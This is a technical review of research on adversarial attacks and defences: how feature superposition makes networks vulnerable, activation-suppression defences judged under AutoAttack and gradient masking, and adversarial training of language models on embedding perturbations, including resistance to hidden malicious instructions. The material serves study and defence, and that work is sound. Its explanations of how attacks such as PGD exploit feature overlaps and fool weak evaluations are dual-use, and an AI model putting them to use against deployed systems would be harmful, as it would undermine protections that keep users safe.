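Adversarial training reduces the number of features that share neurons in toy models and in small classifiers trained on a hard task, but it can raise the number in wide networks trained on an easy task. This matters because when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the features overlap, and an attacker can exploit the overlaps. Experiments have shown that overlaps can make a small network vulnerable, but not how much they contribute to the vulnerability of a full-size classifier.

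### Superposition and interference

Here, a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel, that a layer represents as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across the layer's neurons. A layer with 100 neurons can have at most 100 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than 100 features, some of their directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

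To read off how strongly a feature is present, later layers can project the activations onto its direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ · (vⱼ · vᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the true strength of feature j, and vⱼ is its direction, with length 1. The sum, called interference, runs over all other features, and the dot product vⱼ · vᵢ measures how much two directions overlap. Interference would be zero if all directions were at right angles to each other.

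Suppose 1,000 features share 100 dimensions. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, some positively and some negatively. If an image contains ten features, each with strength 1, their contributions to the reading for an absent feature partly cancel, leaving interference of typically about 0.3. The network can subtract a threshold of, say, 0.5 from every reading and use ReLU to set negative results to zero, so the readings for absent features are usually zero.

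An attacker can move every feature by ε, choosing each sign to match the overlap with feature j. The reading of feature j then shifts by ε + 999 × 0.1 × ε, or about 100ε. Without overlaps it would shift by ε, and with random signs the interference would be only about 3ε. At ε = 0.01, no feature has changed noticeably, but the reading of feature j has risen by about 1, well past the threshold. The arithmetic is the same as for FGSM on image pixels, except that the small contributions here come from other features.

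The factor of 100 applies only if the attacker can move every feature by the full ε. If ε instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, the largest possible shift is ε · √(1 + 999 × 0.1²), or about 3.3ε. Real attackers control pixels, and changing pixels may not move all the features independently.

### Toy models with more and less superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in models small enough to measure superposition directly. Each input is a list of 100 numbers, which serve as the features. The model squeezes them into 20 hidden values and tries to restore the original list:

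h = Wx, x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

A feature's weight vector has a length close to 1 if the model represents the feature and close to 0 if it ignores it. The sum of all the squared weights is therefore roughly the number of represented features, and dividing it by the model's 20 dimensions gives the number of features per dimension. A result of 3 means that about 60 features share the 20 dimensions. This works only because the same weights compress and restore the input. In most networks, later layers can compensate for larger weights, so the sum would be a poor estimate of the number of features.

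Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero. When features are rarely present together, overlaps between them cause few errors, so the model represents more features. They trained 30 models on inputs that typically contained between 10% and 100% of the features. They then attacked each model with one gradient step, 10% as long as the average input, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became.

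Models with more superposition were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In a second version of the experiment, which used attacks calculated from the known overlaps between features, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. However, vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Raising one feature in such a pair pushes the reading of the other below zero, and ReLU then sets it to zero.

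They next trained models at the same sparsity levels on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These models had fewer features per dimension than their standard counterparts and were less vulnerable to attack. In one pair they examined in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard model.

The two experiments support different causal claims. The first changes the sparsity of the data, which affects both superposition and the inputs that the attacker starts from. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should work against their result, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs on for an attack to pass through. That is plausible, but models with more features also give an attacker more features to disturb, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of overlap between features.

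The second experiment keeps the data at each sparsity level the same, so adversarial training must have caused the drop in superposition. This doesn't show that the drop caused the robustness. Many adversarially trained models were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so something else must contribute. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are less vulnerable to attack than others.

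### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues removed superposition altogether. Their inputs contain evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A network has to pass this evidence through a bottleneck layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the correct class can be recalculated from any input, they could discard attacks that had changed the correct class.

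With as many dimensions as classes, the network represented every class at right angles to the others, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget tested. Adding classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed steadily lowered accuracy under attack. When one class was forced to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

This is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation across sparsity levels. But the network is almost as simple as a network can be, and it can solve its task perfectly when it has enough dimensions, which an image classifier may not be able to do.

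They also derived which perturbation should work best. To make class k beat class j, the attacker should change each input in proportion to the overlap between its direction and the difference between the two class directions:

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Wₑ holds the weights that lead into the bottleneck, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions the network uses to read off the two classes. PGD's perturbations matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The match is less impressive than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients.

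The overlaps may also explain why an attack computed on one network often works on another. When the evidence for different classes was unrelated, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. The transfer rate was 98% when strong correlations in the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a bottleneck into vision transformers, just before the class scores. An attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They predicted such side effects from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between these predictions and the effects of actual attacks was 0.89 when the bottleneck had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. On CIFAR-100, the correlation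 fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

A stronger penalty on large weights can also create a bottleneck. In transformers without the extra layer, it reduced the number of dimensions the representation effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations show that attacks have the side effects that the overlaps predict, but not that the overlaps made the attacks easier. Attacks also succeeded with 10 dimensions, where overlaps between class directions explained little of the attacks' structure. Stevinson and colleagues therefore conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Their results support the premise that overlaps can be harmful, but they tested only standard training, so the results can't show whether adversarial training removes overlaps.

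### Sparse autoencoders and the ResNet-18 evidence

In a real classifier, nobody knows the full list of features in advance, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. It first turns a layer's activations x into a longer list z, then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b), x' = W₂z

Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction. Training minimises

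‖x − x'‖² + λ · Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder reconstructs each set of activations with as few active features as it can. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k most active features.

Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders of both kinds on the four main blocks of ResNet-18s that others had trained on ImageNet. One network had standard training, and the others had trained against attacks with a Euclidean length of up to 1, 3 or 5. With the same number of active features (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer that packs in more features is harder for an autoencoder to reconstruct.

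Gorton and Lewis first rescaled each network's activations, so the difference in reconstruction error isn't just due to activation size. But reconstruction error is only indirect evidence of overlap. For example, if a layer represented 100 features at right angles, with 40 active in every image, an autoencoder limited to 8 active features would reconstruct it badly even though no features overlap. Adversarial training could therefore lower the error by reducing how many features are active at once. Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for how the error could fall without a change in superposition, but this seems to be one.

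The ResNet-18 experiment also tests causation in only one direction, by changing the training and observing the activations. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness, so they can't say how much superposition affects it.

### When adversarial training raises the count

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use autoencoders to count features instead. Simply counting every feature that is ever active would give a rare, faint one as much weight as a common one. They therefore calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity across many inputs, and from these shares the number of effective features:

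F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

If four features have equal shares of the activity, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons, so some features must overlap. On 100 toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true level of superposition.

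They then trained networks with and without PGD attacks, varying the number of classes, the difficulty of the images and the width of the network. The small networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and the ResNet-18s classified CIFAR-10:

| Network and task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Up to twice as many |
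| Small networks, ten classes | Up to 60% fewer, mainly in early layers |
| One hidden layer, 8 neurons, digits | Fewer, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 neurons, digits | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18, deep layers | Up to four times as many |
| ResNet-18 at a quarter of the width, deep layers | No increase |

According to Bereska and colleagues, adversarial training increases the number of features when a network has spare capacity and reduces it when capacity is scarce. The added features may serve as extra evidence that an attacker also has to overcome. The results for images of clothing, which are harder to classify than digits, shifted towards fewer features, as this account predicts.

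Some results don't fit this pattern. With three classes, mild adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features, and stronger training then reduced it below its starting value. Some fully connected networks had fewer features with two classes than with three. The counts also depend on the autoencoder's settings, so they are useful mainly for comparing networks measured in the same way.

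The increases rule out the claim that adversarial training always reduces the number of features. They are weaker evidence against the idea that overlaps cause vulnerability, because Bereska and colleagues report changes relative to the standard network, and a layer can gain features without any of them overlapping. If a layer with 512 neurons quadrupled its effective features from 50 to 200, each feature could still have its own direction at right angles to the rest. The fourfold increase in the deep layers of the ResNet-18 therefore matters less than whether those layers went past one effective feature per neuron.

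The two ResNet-18 results seem to conflict, since one suggests less superposition after adversarial training and the other finds more features in deep layers. The difference in tasks may explain this. A ResNet-18 may well be short of capacity for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, while it has plenty for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The size of the ImageNet networks is also in some doubt, because Gorton and Lewis give the widths of the four blocks as 256 to 2,048 channels, which match a ResNet-50 rather than a ResNet-18 (64 to 512).

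The measures also differ, and could give conflicting results even for the same network. Reconstruction error depends on how many features are active in each image, while F depends on how many the layer uses across all images. Suppose adversarial training changes a layer from 100 features, with 40 active per image, to 400 features, with 8 active per image. Reconstruction error would fall and F would rise from 100 to 400, assuming the layer uses all features equally. Applying both measures to the same pair of networks would show whether this happens.

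### Which features disappear?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) returned to the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions to find out what adversarial training removes. He counted a feature as dropped if its direction had a length below 0.01. At four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90, adversarially trained models dropped more features than standard ones.

To see which features the adversarially trained model dropped, Elimadi made 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6 and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The weak features stand in for non-robust ones. At every sparsity level, the adversarially trained model kept the 30 strong features and dropped the 70 weak ones. The standard model kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels.

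The result is clear-cut partly because of the numbers chosen. At a sparsity of 0.90, a typical input contains three strong features with values of about 5.7, so its length is nearly 10. The attack can change the input by up to 10% of the average length, or a little under 1. No weak feature is larger than 0.2, so the attack can overwhelm any of them, while representing them improves the reconstruction very little. Testing a ratio of strong to weak feature values less extreme than 30 to 1 would show how weak a feature has to be before adversarial training removes it.

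Elimadi also reports that dropped features interfere more with other features than kept ones do. This is hard to interpret because the calculation first rescales the weights. Without rescaling, a direction with almost no length causes almost no interference, so the result for dropped features may describe directions that the model hardly uses.

Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes, and the main result fits the one in which a model is short of capacity. Adversarial training should reduce the number of features in such a model, and the toy model is one because it has only 20 dimensions for 100 features. It can't test the other regime because its task is to restore a fixed list of 100 numbers, so it gains nothing from learning more than 100 features. A classifier with spare neurons, by contrast, can learn several detectors for the same class. Even in the toy model, the effect is limited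 to a range of sparsity. Elimadi left out levels of 0.70 and below, where both kinds of model drop most features, and levels of 0.98 and above, where both represent all of them.

The toy model supports only the claim that when a network can't represent every feature, it drops the ones an attacker can reverse most easily. This agrees with evidence that adversarial training makes whole classifiers rely less on non-robust features. But a classifier could still end up with more features in total if it gains more robust features than it loses non-robust ones.

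### Feature purification

An older theory explains robustness without any change in the number of features. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, assume that each input is a sum of a few features from a large set, plus noise. They analyse a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. After standard training, a neuron's weights consist mostly of one feature's direction, but they also contain a small amount of nearly all the others:

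w = (large) · Mⱼ + Σ (small) · Mᵢ

Mⱼ is the direction of the neuron's main feature, and the sum over all other features is called a dense mixture. Suppose there are 10,000 features and the neuron has a weight of 1 for its main feature and 0.005, with varying signs, for each of the others. With a clean input that has 25 active features of size 1, the mixture changes the neuron's sum by only about 0.025, which does no harm. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.01, matching the sign of the neuron's weight for it, changes the sum by 0.5.

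In this theory, adversarial training removes the mixture and leaves the main feature in place. Allen-Zhu and Li prove for their model that standard training produces an accurate but fragile network, and that adversarial training, even with a simple gradient attack, makes it robust to every perturbation of the same size. Researchers still use this theory. For example, *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) builds on it to describe what a network learns from clean images.

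The harm again comes from many small contributions that an attacker can line up. Superposition makes features overlap because there are too few dimensions to keep them separate. In this model, however, the features are at right angles in the input and don't outnumber the dimensions, yet dense mixtures still build up during training. A network could therefore suffer from interference without superposition, and adding neurons wouldn't necessarily help.

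The theories also predict different changes in the number of features. Purification should leave it roughly the same, while Elimadi's account requires it to fall. Bereska and colleagues measured changes ranging from 60% fewer features to four times as many, which suggests that real networks do more than clean up their existing features. But those networks may have learned different features during adversarial training, whereas purification describes changes to features a network has already learned. A closer test would be to continue training a finished standard network on attacked images and check whether each neuron keeps its main feature while its small weights for other features shrink.

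### Narrow networks that are more robust

Some critics of the superposition account point to experiments in which narrow networks were harder to attack than wide ones. If superposition makes networks vulnerable, narrow networks should be easier to attack, because each layer has fewer neurons for the same information. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks of different shapes. Among networks that needed the same amount of computation, deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. One of their deep, narrow designs was more robust than a standard wide network with 14 times as many weights.

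*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) suggests the same conclusion. It reports that narrowing the deeper layers, up to a limit, improves robustness.

These results count against a simple rule that wider networks are safer. They are weaker evidence against the superposition account, partly because narrowness helps only up to a point. Huang and colleagues describe a network's shape by dividing its number of blocks by the sum of that number and its total width, measured in multiples of a basic width. Robustness peaked when this ratio was about 0.7 and fell quickly above that. A shortage of neurons could explain the fall, although very deep networks may also be harder to train.

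Equal computation doesn't mean an equal number of neurons, either. The computation in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width, so a network with half the width can have four times as many layers for the same computation, and twice as many neurons in total. The deeper network may have more room for features if different layers handle different ones, but it has less if every layer has to carry the same features, since each layer is half as wide. Which case is closer to the truth has to be tested, because it can't be inferred from width alone.

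All of the networks that Huang and colleagues compared were also adversarially trained. According to Bereska and colleagues, this training reduces the number of features in narrow networks and can increase it in wide ones. A narrow network may therefore have no more features per neuron than a wide one. To test for superposition, researchers would have to count the effective features per neuron in each network and repeat the comparison on networks with standard training.

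## Can a network be made more robust by adjusting its activations directly?

Adjusting activations directly can make an adversarially trained network more robust, but under the strongest attacks the gain is usually three percentage points or less. Such defences also test whether certain activation changes cause errors, because each defence prevents or shrinks the changes suspected of causing them. If those changes do cause errors, accuracy under attack should rise even when the attacker knows about the defence, and adjusting other neurons in the same way should help less.

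### AutoAttack and gradient masking

A PGD attack can fail because the network is robust or because the defence only hides the gradient that the attack needs. The second case is called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

AutoAttack reduces the risk of mistaking one case for the other. As Kulkarni and Weng describe it, AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses; FAB, which looks for the nearest point where the prediction changes; and Square, a black-box attack that uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed, and the network counts as robust on an image only if all four fail. One of the Auto-PGD losses is a ratio of differences between class scores, so a defence can't weaken it just by shrinking all the scores by the same factor.

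Gradient masking can still make a network seem more robust under AutoAttack than it is. Kulkarni and Weng tested CAAA, a defence that adds its own small perturbation to each image to counteract the attacker's. A ResNet-18 with CAAA classified 75.5% of images correctly under AutoAttack. But when they computed the attacker's perturbations on the same network without CAAA and then switched CAAA on, accuracy was 52.5%, the same as with no defence.

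### Stabilising sensitive neurons

Zhang and colleagues tried to hold the most sensitive neurons steady during training. They started from a standard VGG-16, picked the most sensitive 10% of neurons in each layer, and retrained the network on

loss = adversarial training loss + λ · Σ over sensitive neurons of [ Σ |a(x) − a(x')| / d ]

The added penalty is each neuron's sensitivity for the current pair of images, and λ, set to 5, controls its weight. They retrained only the last six convolutional layers and left the first seven as standard training had set them. For comparison, they applied the penalty to random neurons and to all neurons:

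| Neurons stabilised | Clean images | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training only) | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| Most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% |
| Random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| All | 85.2% | 37.9% |

Stabilising the sensitive neurons gave 4.1 points more accuracy under PGD than stabilising random ones, which supports the claim that the choice of neurons matters. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gain over adversarial training alone, because accuracy also rose by 1.5 and 1.9 points under two black-box attacks. But these tests are weaker than AutoAttack, and the PGD attack took only ten steps.

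The comparison with all neurons is harder to interpret because the penalty covered ten times as many neurons. If λ stayed at 5, the penalty may have been too strong, and a smaller λ might have worked as well as selecting the sensitive neurons. A better baseline than the first row would be the same six layers retrained on attacked images without any penalty, which would show more directly what the penalty adds.

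Zhang and colleagues also tried updating the list of sensitive neurons after every pass through the training data. This gave 39.4% accuracy under PGD, about the same as with the fixed list from the standard network. On 200 ImageNet classes, using the fixed list raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 13.0%.

### Suppressing channels by class

Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) targets the rarely active channels that attacks switch on. Bai and colleagues insert a small module near the end of the network. The module averages each channel's activation map and passes the averages to an extra linear classifier, which learns one weight per channel and class. The module then multiplies each channel by its weight for the correct class during training, or for the class the extra classifier predicts at test time. Channels with weights near zero for that class contribute little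 to the next layer.

In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CAS raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 46.5% to 48.9%, and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 86.8%. When Bai and colleagues kept the extra classifier but left out the multiplication, accuracy under PGD fell to 44.2%. The gain therefore depended on changing the activations.

The attack they used combined the losses of the final prediction and the module in a fixed proportion. Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose the proportion:

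| Target of the 20-step PGD attack | Accuracy with CAS |
|---|---|
| Final prediction only | 88.5% |
| Both, with twice the weight on the modules | 49.8% |
| First module only | 45.3% |

Without CAS, the network reached 46.6%. In the first row, accuracy under attack is higher than on clean images (86.7%), a clear sign of gradient masking. This probably happens because choosing a class is an all-or-nothing step. A small change in the activations usually leaves the choice the same, so the attacker can't use the gradient of the final loss to find out how to change it. An attack on the module itself can change the choice, and the final prediction then tends to change too.

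The same weakness may explain why CAS raised accuracy under NAttack, a black-box attack, from 45.1% to 83.3%, which Bai and colleagues present as a strength. An attacker who sees only the final output gets little information about how close the module is to choosing another class.

Yan and colleagues also object that nobody had shown CAS suppresses the channels it is meant to suppress. Bai and colleagues showed that rarely active channels became less active on attacked images, but not that these channels lower the correct class's score. The formula also gives reason for doubt, because multiplying a channel by a negative weight for the chosen class reverses the channel's sign instead of suppressing it.

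### Masking channels by relevance

CIFS, the alternative that Yan and colleagues propose, calculates each channel's relevance explicitly. A small probe network makes a first prediction from the layer's activations. CIFS then adds up the probe's two highest class scores, computes how this sum would change with each channel, and turns the result into a multiplier that can't be negative. One version uses

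multiplier = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · relevance))

A channel with a relevance of −0.3 keeps about 5% of its activation, and one with a relevance of 0.3 keeps about 95%. This version tests whether silencing negatively relevant channels helps. Two other versions also give more relevant channels larger multipliers, to test whether activations should match relevance. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 49.9% with the first version, and to 50.4% and 51.2% with the other two, so most of the gain came from silencing the negatively relevant channels.

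CIFS uses the probe's top two class scores because an attack often makes the probe rank the correct class second. With only the top score, a misclassification by the probe makes CIFS keep the wrong channels, and accuracy is 47.2%. With two scores, the probe classified 48.7% of images correctly under an attack aimed at it, while the whole network classified 55.0% correctly. The later layers therefore corrected some of the probe's errors.

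Much of the improvement comes from slowing the decline that sets in when adversarial training goes on too long. At the end of training, CIFS raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under 100-step PGD from 44.7% to 48.7%. At each network's best point in training, accuracy was 49.5% without CIFS and 49.8% with it. In a wide ResNet, CIFS lowered the best score from 54.2% to 52.0%. Combining CIFS with TRADES also lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD, from 48.8% to 43.7%. If over-active channels were a main cause of errors, suppressing them should help more consistently.

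### Keeping only the predicted class's neurons

Kulkarni and Weng designed IG-Defense (interpretability-guided defence) to stop activation from shifting from the correct class's neurons to another class's. It requires no further training and runs each image through an adversarially trained network twice. The first pass gives a provisional class. In the layer before the class scores, the second pass keeps only the neurons most important to that class and silences the rest. It keeps 50 neurons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 750 on ImageNet.

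They tested it on networks from RobustBench, a standard benchmark that uses AutoAttack to evaluate robust classifiers. Accuracy under attack rose by an average of 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 4.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet.

However, the defence depends on the provisional class. If an attack makes the first pass predict "dog" for a cat, the second pass keeps the dog neurons and discards evidence for "cat". An attacker can exploit this by computing the perturbation on the network without the defence. Kulkarni and Weng therefore add a little random noise to the image in the first pass. They tested the defence with nine attacks, six of them computed on the undefended network, and counted an image as correct only if all nine failed. By this measure, the defence raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 1.5 points.

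They also removed parts of the defence one at a time in a wide ResNet, ranking its neurons with CLIP:

| Neurons kept | Noise in first pass | AutoAttack | All nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, one pass | No | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| All, one pass | Yes | 56.19% | 56.14% |
| 50 random per class | Yes | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| 50 most important per class | No | 59.00% | 56.12% |
| 50 most important per class | Yes | 60.26% | 57.46% |

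Adjusting randomly chosen neurons didn't improve robustness, so the ranking matters. But without noise, the entire gain measured with AutoAttack disappeared under the nine attacks. Noise alone didn't help either, so the defence needs both the adjustment and the noise. This makes it harder to attribute the gain only to blocking the activation shift.

Several checks suggest that gradient masking isn't severe. On a ResNet-18 with IG-Defense, AutoAttack worked better than the gradient-free Square attack alone, so gradients were useful to the attacker. Accuracy fell below 1% when the perturbation budget grew to 32/255, as expected if masking isn't severe.

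However, some perturbations computed on the undefended network fooled the defended one more often than AutoAttack applied directly to it. Both had the same budget, so an ideal direct attack would have done at least as well. The direct attacks must therefore have missed some harmful perturbations, and a better one might reduce the 1.5 points further. The wide ResNet's reported accuracy of 57.88% under all nine attacks, with the leave-one-out ranking, is also too high, because one of those attacks alone lowers it to 57.32%.

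### Rescaling activations in both directions

A3, for activation amplification and attenuation, is the newest of these defences. Gonçalves and colleagues published it in June 2026. It scales channels down without removing them completely. A learned layer selects a group of channels in the network's last block. If s₁ is the total activation of all channels and s₂ that of the selected group, the module computes

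f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

It multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If the total is 1,000 and the selected group accounts for 100, f is about 0.67, so the selected channels keep about a third of their activation and the others keep about two thirds.

During training, the module also produces an amplified version, with factors of 1 + f and 2 − f. One added loss term penalises the network if the attenuated version has a higher loss on attacked images than the amplified version. Another term pulls the attenuated scores for clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the amplified ones. At test time, the network uses only the attenuated version.

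Gonçalves and colleagues compared A3 with the earlier defences on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. PGD took 100 steps:

| Defence | Clean images | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Difference between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.04% | 47.51% | 44.28% | 3.2 points |
| With CAS | 82.45% | 48.93% | 43.40% | 5.5 points |
| With CIFS | 80.62% | 49.45% | 43.65% | 5.8 points |
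| With A3 | 84.37% | 57.01% | 47.28% | 9.7 points |

CAS and CIFS improve accuracy under PGD but reduce it under AutoAttack, so anyone who tested only with PGD would conclude that suppressing these channels helps. The original papers reported gains under AutoAttack as well, of 2.8 points for CAS and 2.2 for CIFS at the end of training. However, Yan and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's attacks and 2,000 images, so their 2.2-point gain amounts to 44 images. They also found that CAS lowered accuracy from 44.0% to 42.7%, but they put modules in two blocks, whereas Bai and colleagues got their best PGD result with one.

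A3 scores highest under both attacks, but its lead over adversarial training alone shrinks from 9.5 points under PGD to 3.0 under AutoAttack. Most of the gain under PGD is therefore due to a weakness of that attack. This may be because A3's scaling factors depend on the image, so PGD may mostly shrink all the class scores, as it may in other failed attacks. Under PGD-100, the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 44% with A3 and 64% without, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

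Gonçalves and colleagues also changed how the module treats activations in the A3 network:

| Treatment of activations | Clean images | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation, as designed | 84.37% | 57.01% | 47.28% |
| Module switched off | 85.11% | 48.87% | 46.72% |
| Selected channels removed | 85.04% | 48.27% | 46.55% |
| Only selected channels kept | 32.40% | 19.26% | 15.13% |

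With the module off, the network still scores 2.4 points higher under AutoAttack than the one trained without A3. Attenuating the activations at test time adds only 0.6 points, so about four fifths of the gain comes from what the network learned during training.

Removing the selected channels also directly tests whether attacks cause errors by activating them. Accuracy on clean images hardly depends on these channels, so if attacks did work this way, removing the channels should improve accuracy under attack. Instead, accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly, from 46.7% to 46.6%. In this network, most of the errors don't seem to come from the channels that A3 attenuates.

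### How strong is the causal evidence?

Stabilising sensitive neurons worked better than stabilising random ones, and keeping a class's important neurons worked better than keeping a random set. These comparisons are the best evidence that some neurons matter more to an attack's success than others.

The effects are small, though. With A3, the ResNet-18 still misclassifies more than half of the images under AutoAttack. CIFS raised accuracy on all classes under PGD by only 3.2 points, even though it prevented many of the activation changes it targeted. For attacked airplane images, it cut the average activation of most negatively relevant channels from above a tenth of the largest channel's to below a twentieth. Either excess activity in these channels causes few of the errors, or attacks succeed in other ways once it is reduced, as they can after the removal of 16 filters from Inception-v3.

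Stabilising neurons, CAS, CIFS and A3 all involve training that changes the network's weights, so a gain in robustness could come from better features instead of the activation adjustment itself. IG-Defense better isolates the effect of the adjustment because it leaves the weights unchanged, but its gain under adaptive attack is only about 1.5 points and depends on added noise.

All these gains come from networks that also had adversarial training, so the methods supplement it. Applying the same adjustments to a standard network, where attacks move activations much farther, would better test whether those movements cause the errors. If they do, preventing them should help standard networks most, including against an attacker who knows about the defence.

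## Does adversarial training change language models in the same way?

Adversarial training has some of the same effects on language models as on image classifiers, but the evidence is much more limited. In GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, adversarial training made activations easier for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct and made the model worse at one of two tasks. It can also change how larger chat models represent refusal. Few studies examine single neurons, so most neuron-level findings from image classifiers remain untested on language models.

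### Why developers attack embeddings

FGSM and PGD change every pixel of an image a little. An attacker can't change text this way because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token is 1% of the way from "good" to "bad". An attacker who may add 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 has about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences.

The model's first step is to replace each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small) that it learned in training. These numbers can change by small amounts, so developers run PGD on them instead. If E(v) is the embedding of token v, the attacked version of a text with n tokens is

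E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) trained text classifiers this way. They fixed the scale of the embeddings because the model could otherwise learn embeddings so large that a perturbation of length ε made no difference. On film reviews, a variant of the method cut the error rate on ordinary text from 7.4% to 5.9%, whereas adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on clean images. But a shifted embedding doesn't match any word, so an attacker can't produce it by typing. They therefore presented the method as a way to reduce overfitting, not as a defence.

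In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained five chat models against embedding perturbations 5% to 10% as long as the average embedding. The models became more robust to attacks made of real text. An earlier method, which searched for text attacks during training, needed 299 times as much computation.

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) prove an upper limit on a simplified transformer's error when it solves regression problems under attacks on the input. This limit falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. In practice, training with embedding perturbations doesn't always help. *SecPO* (2026) tested six versions of embedding attacks for training Llama 3.1 8B to resist malicious instructions hidden in its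 input, and none improved on training with a fixed set of written attacks.

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper in the network. If f stands for the layers up to a chosen point and g for the remaining ones, the objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue that deep activations represent abstract concepts, so perturbing them can reveal failures that are hard to find by searching through inputs. But some of the perturbed activations could never arise from a real input.

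They plotted robustness to new kinds of attack against clean performance and measured the area under the curve. In an image classifier, latent training improved this area by 68% more than perturbing pixels did. In a text classifier, it improved the area by only 1.1% more than perturbing embeddings did.

### GPT-2 Small, trained two ways

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, ran the closest equivalent to Zhang and colleagues' comparison of two VGG-16s. He further trained two copies of the pretrained GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order. He trained one copy on clean text only, and the other to minimise an equal mix of the loss on clean text and the loss under attack. The attack perturbed the embeddings in ten PGD steps, by up to 10% of their average length.

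He had first tried to train models from scratch, but the standard model didn't reliably learn the task he wanted to study. A model he trained this way against a one-step attack had a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under a ten-step attack. Image classifiers trained with FGSM can fail against PGD in much the same way.

A language model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the token that comes next, measured in nats. The ten-step attack raised the average loss by 1.642 nats in the standard model and by 0.362 nats in the adversarially trained one. This means the attack divided the probability of the right token by a geometric average of about 5.2 in the standard model and 1.4 in the adversarially trained one. Elimadi didn't test attacks made of real text, so these figures describe only robustness to shifted embeddings.

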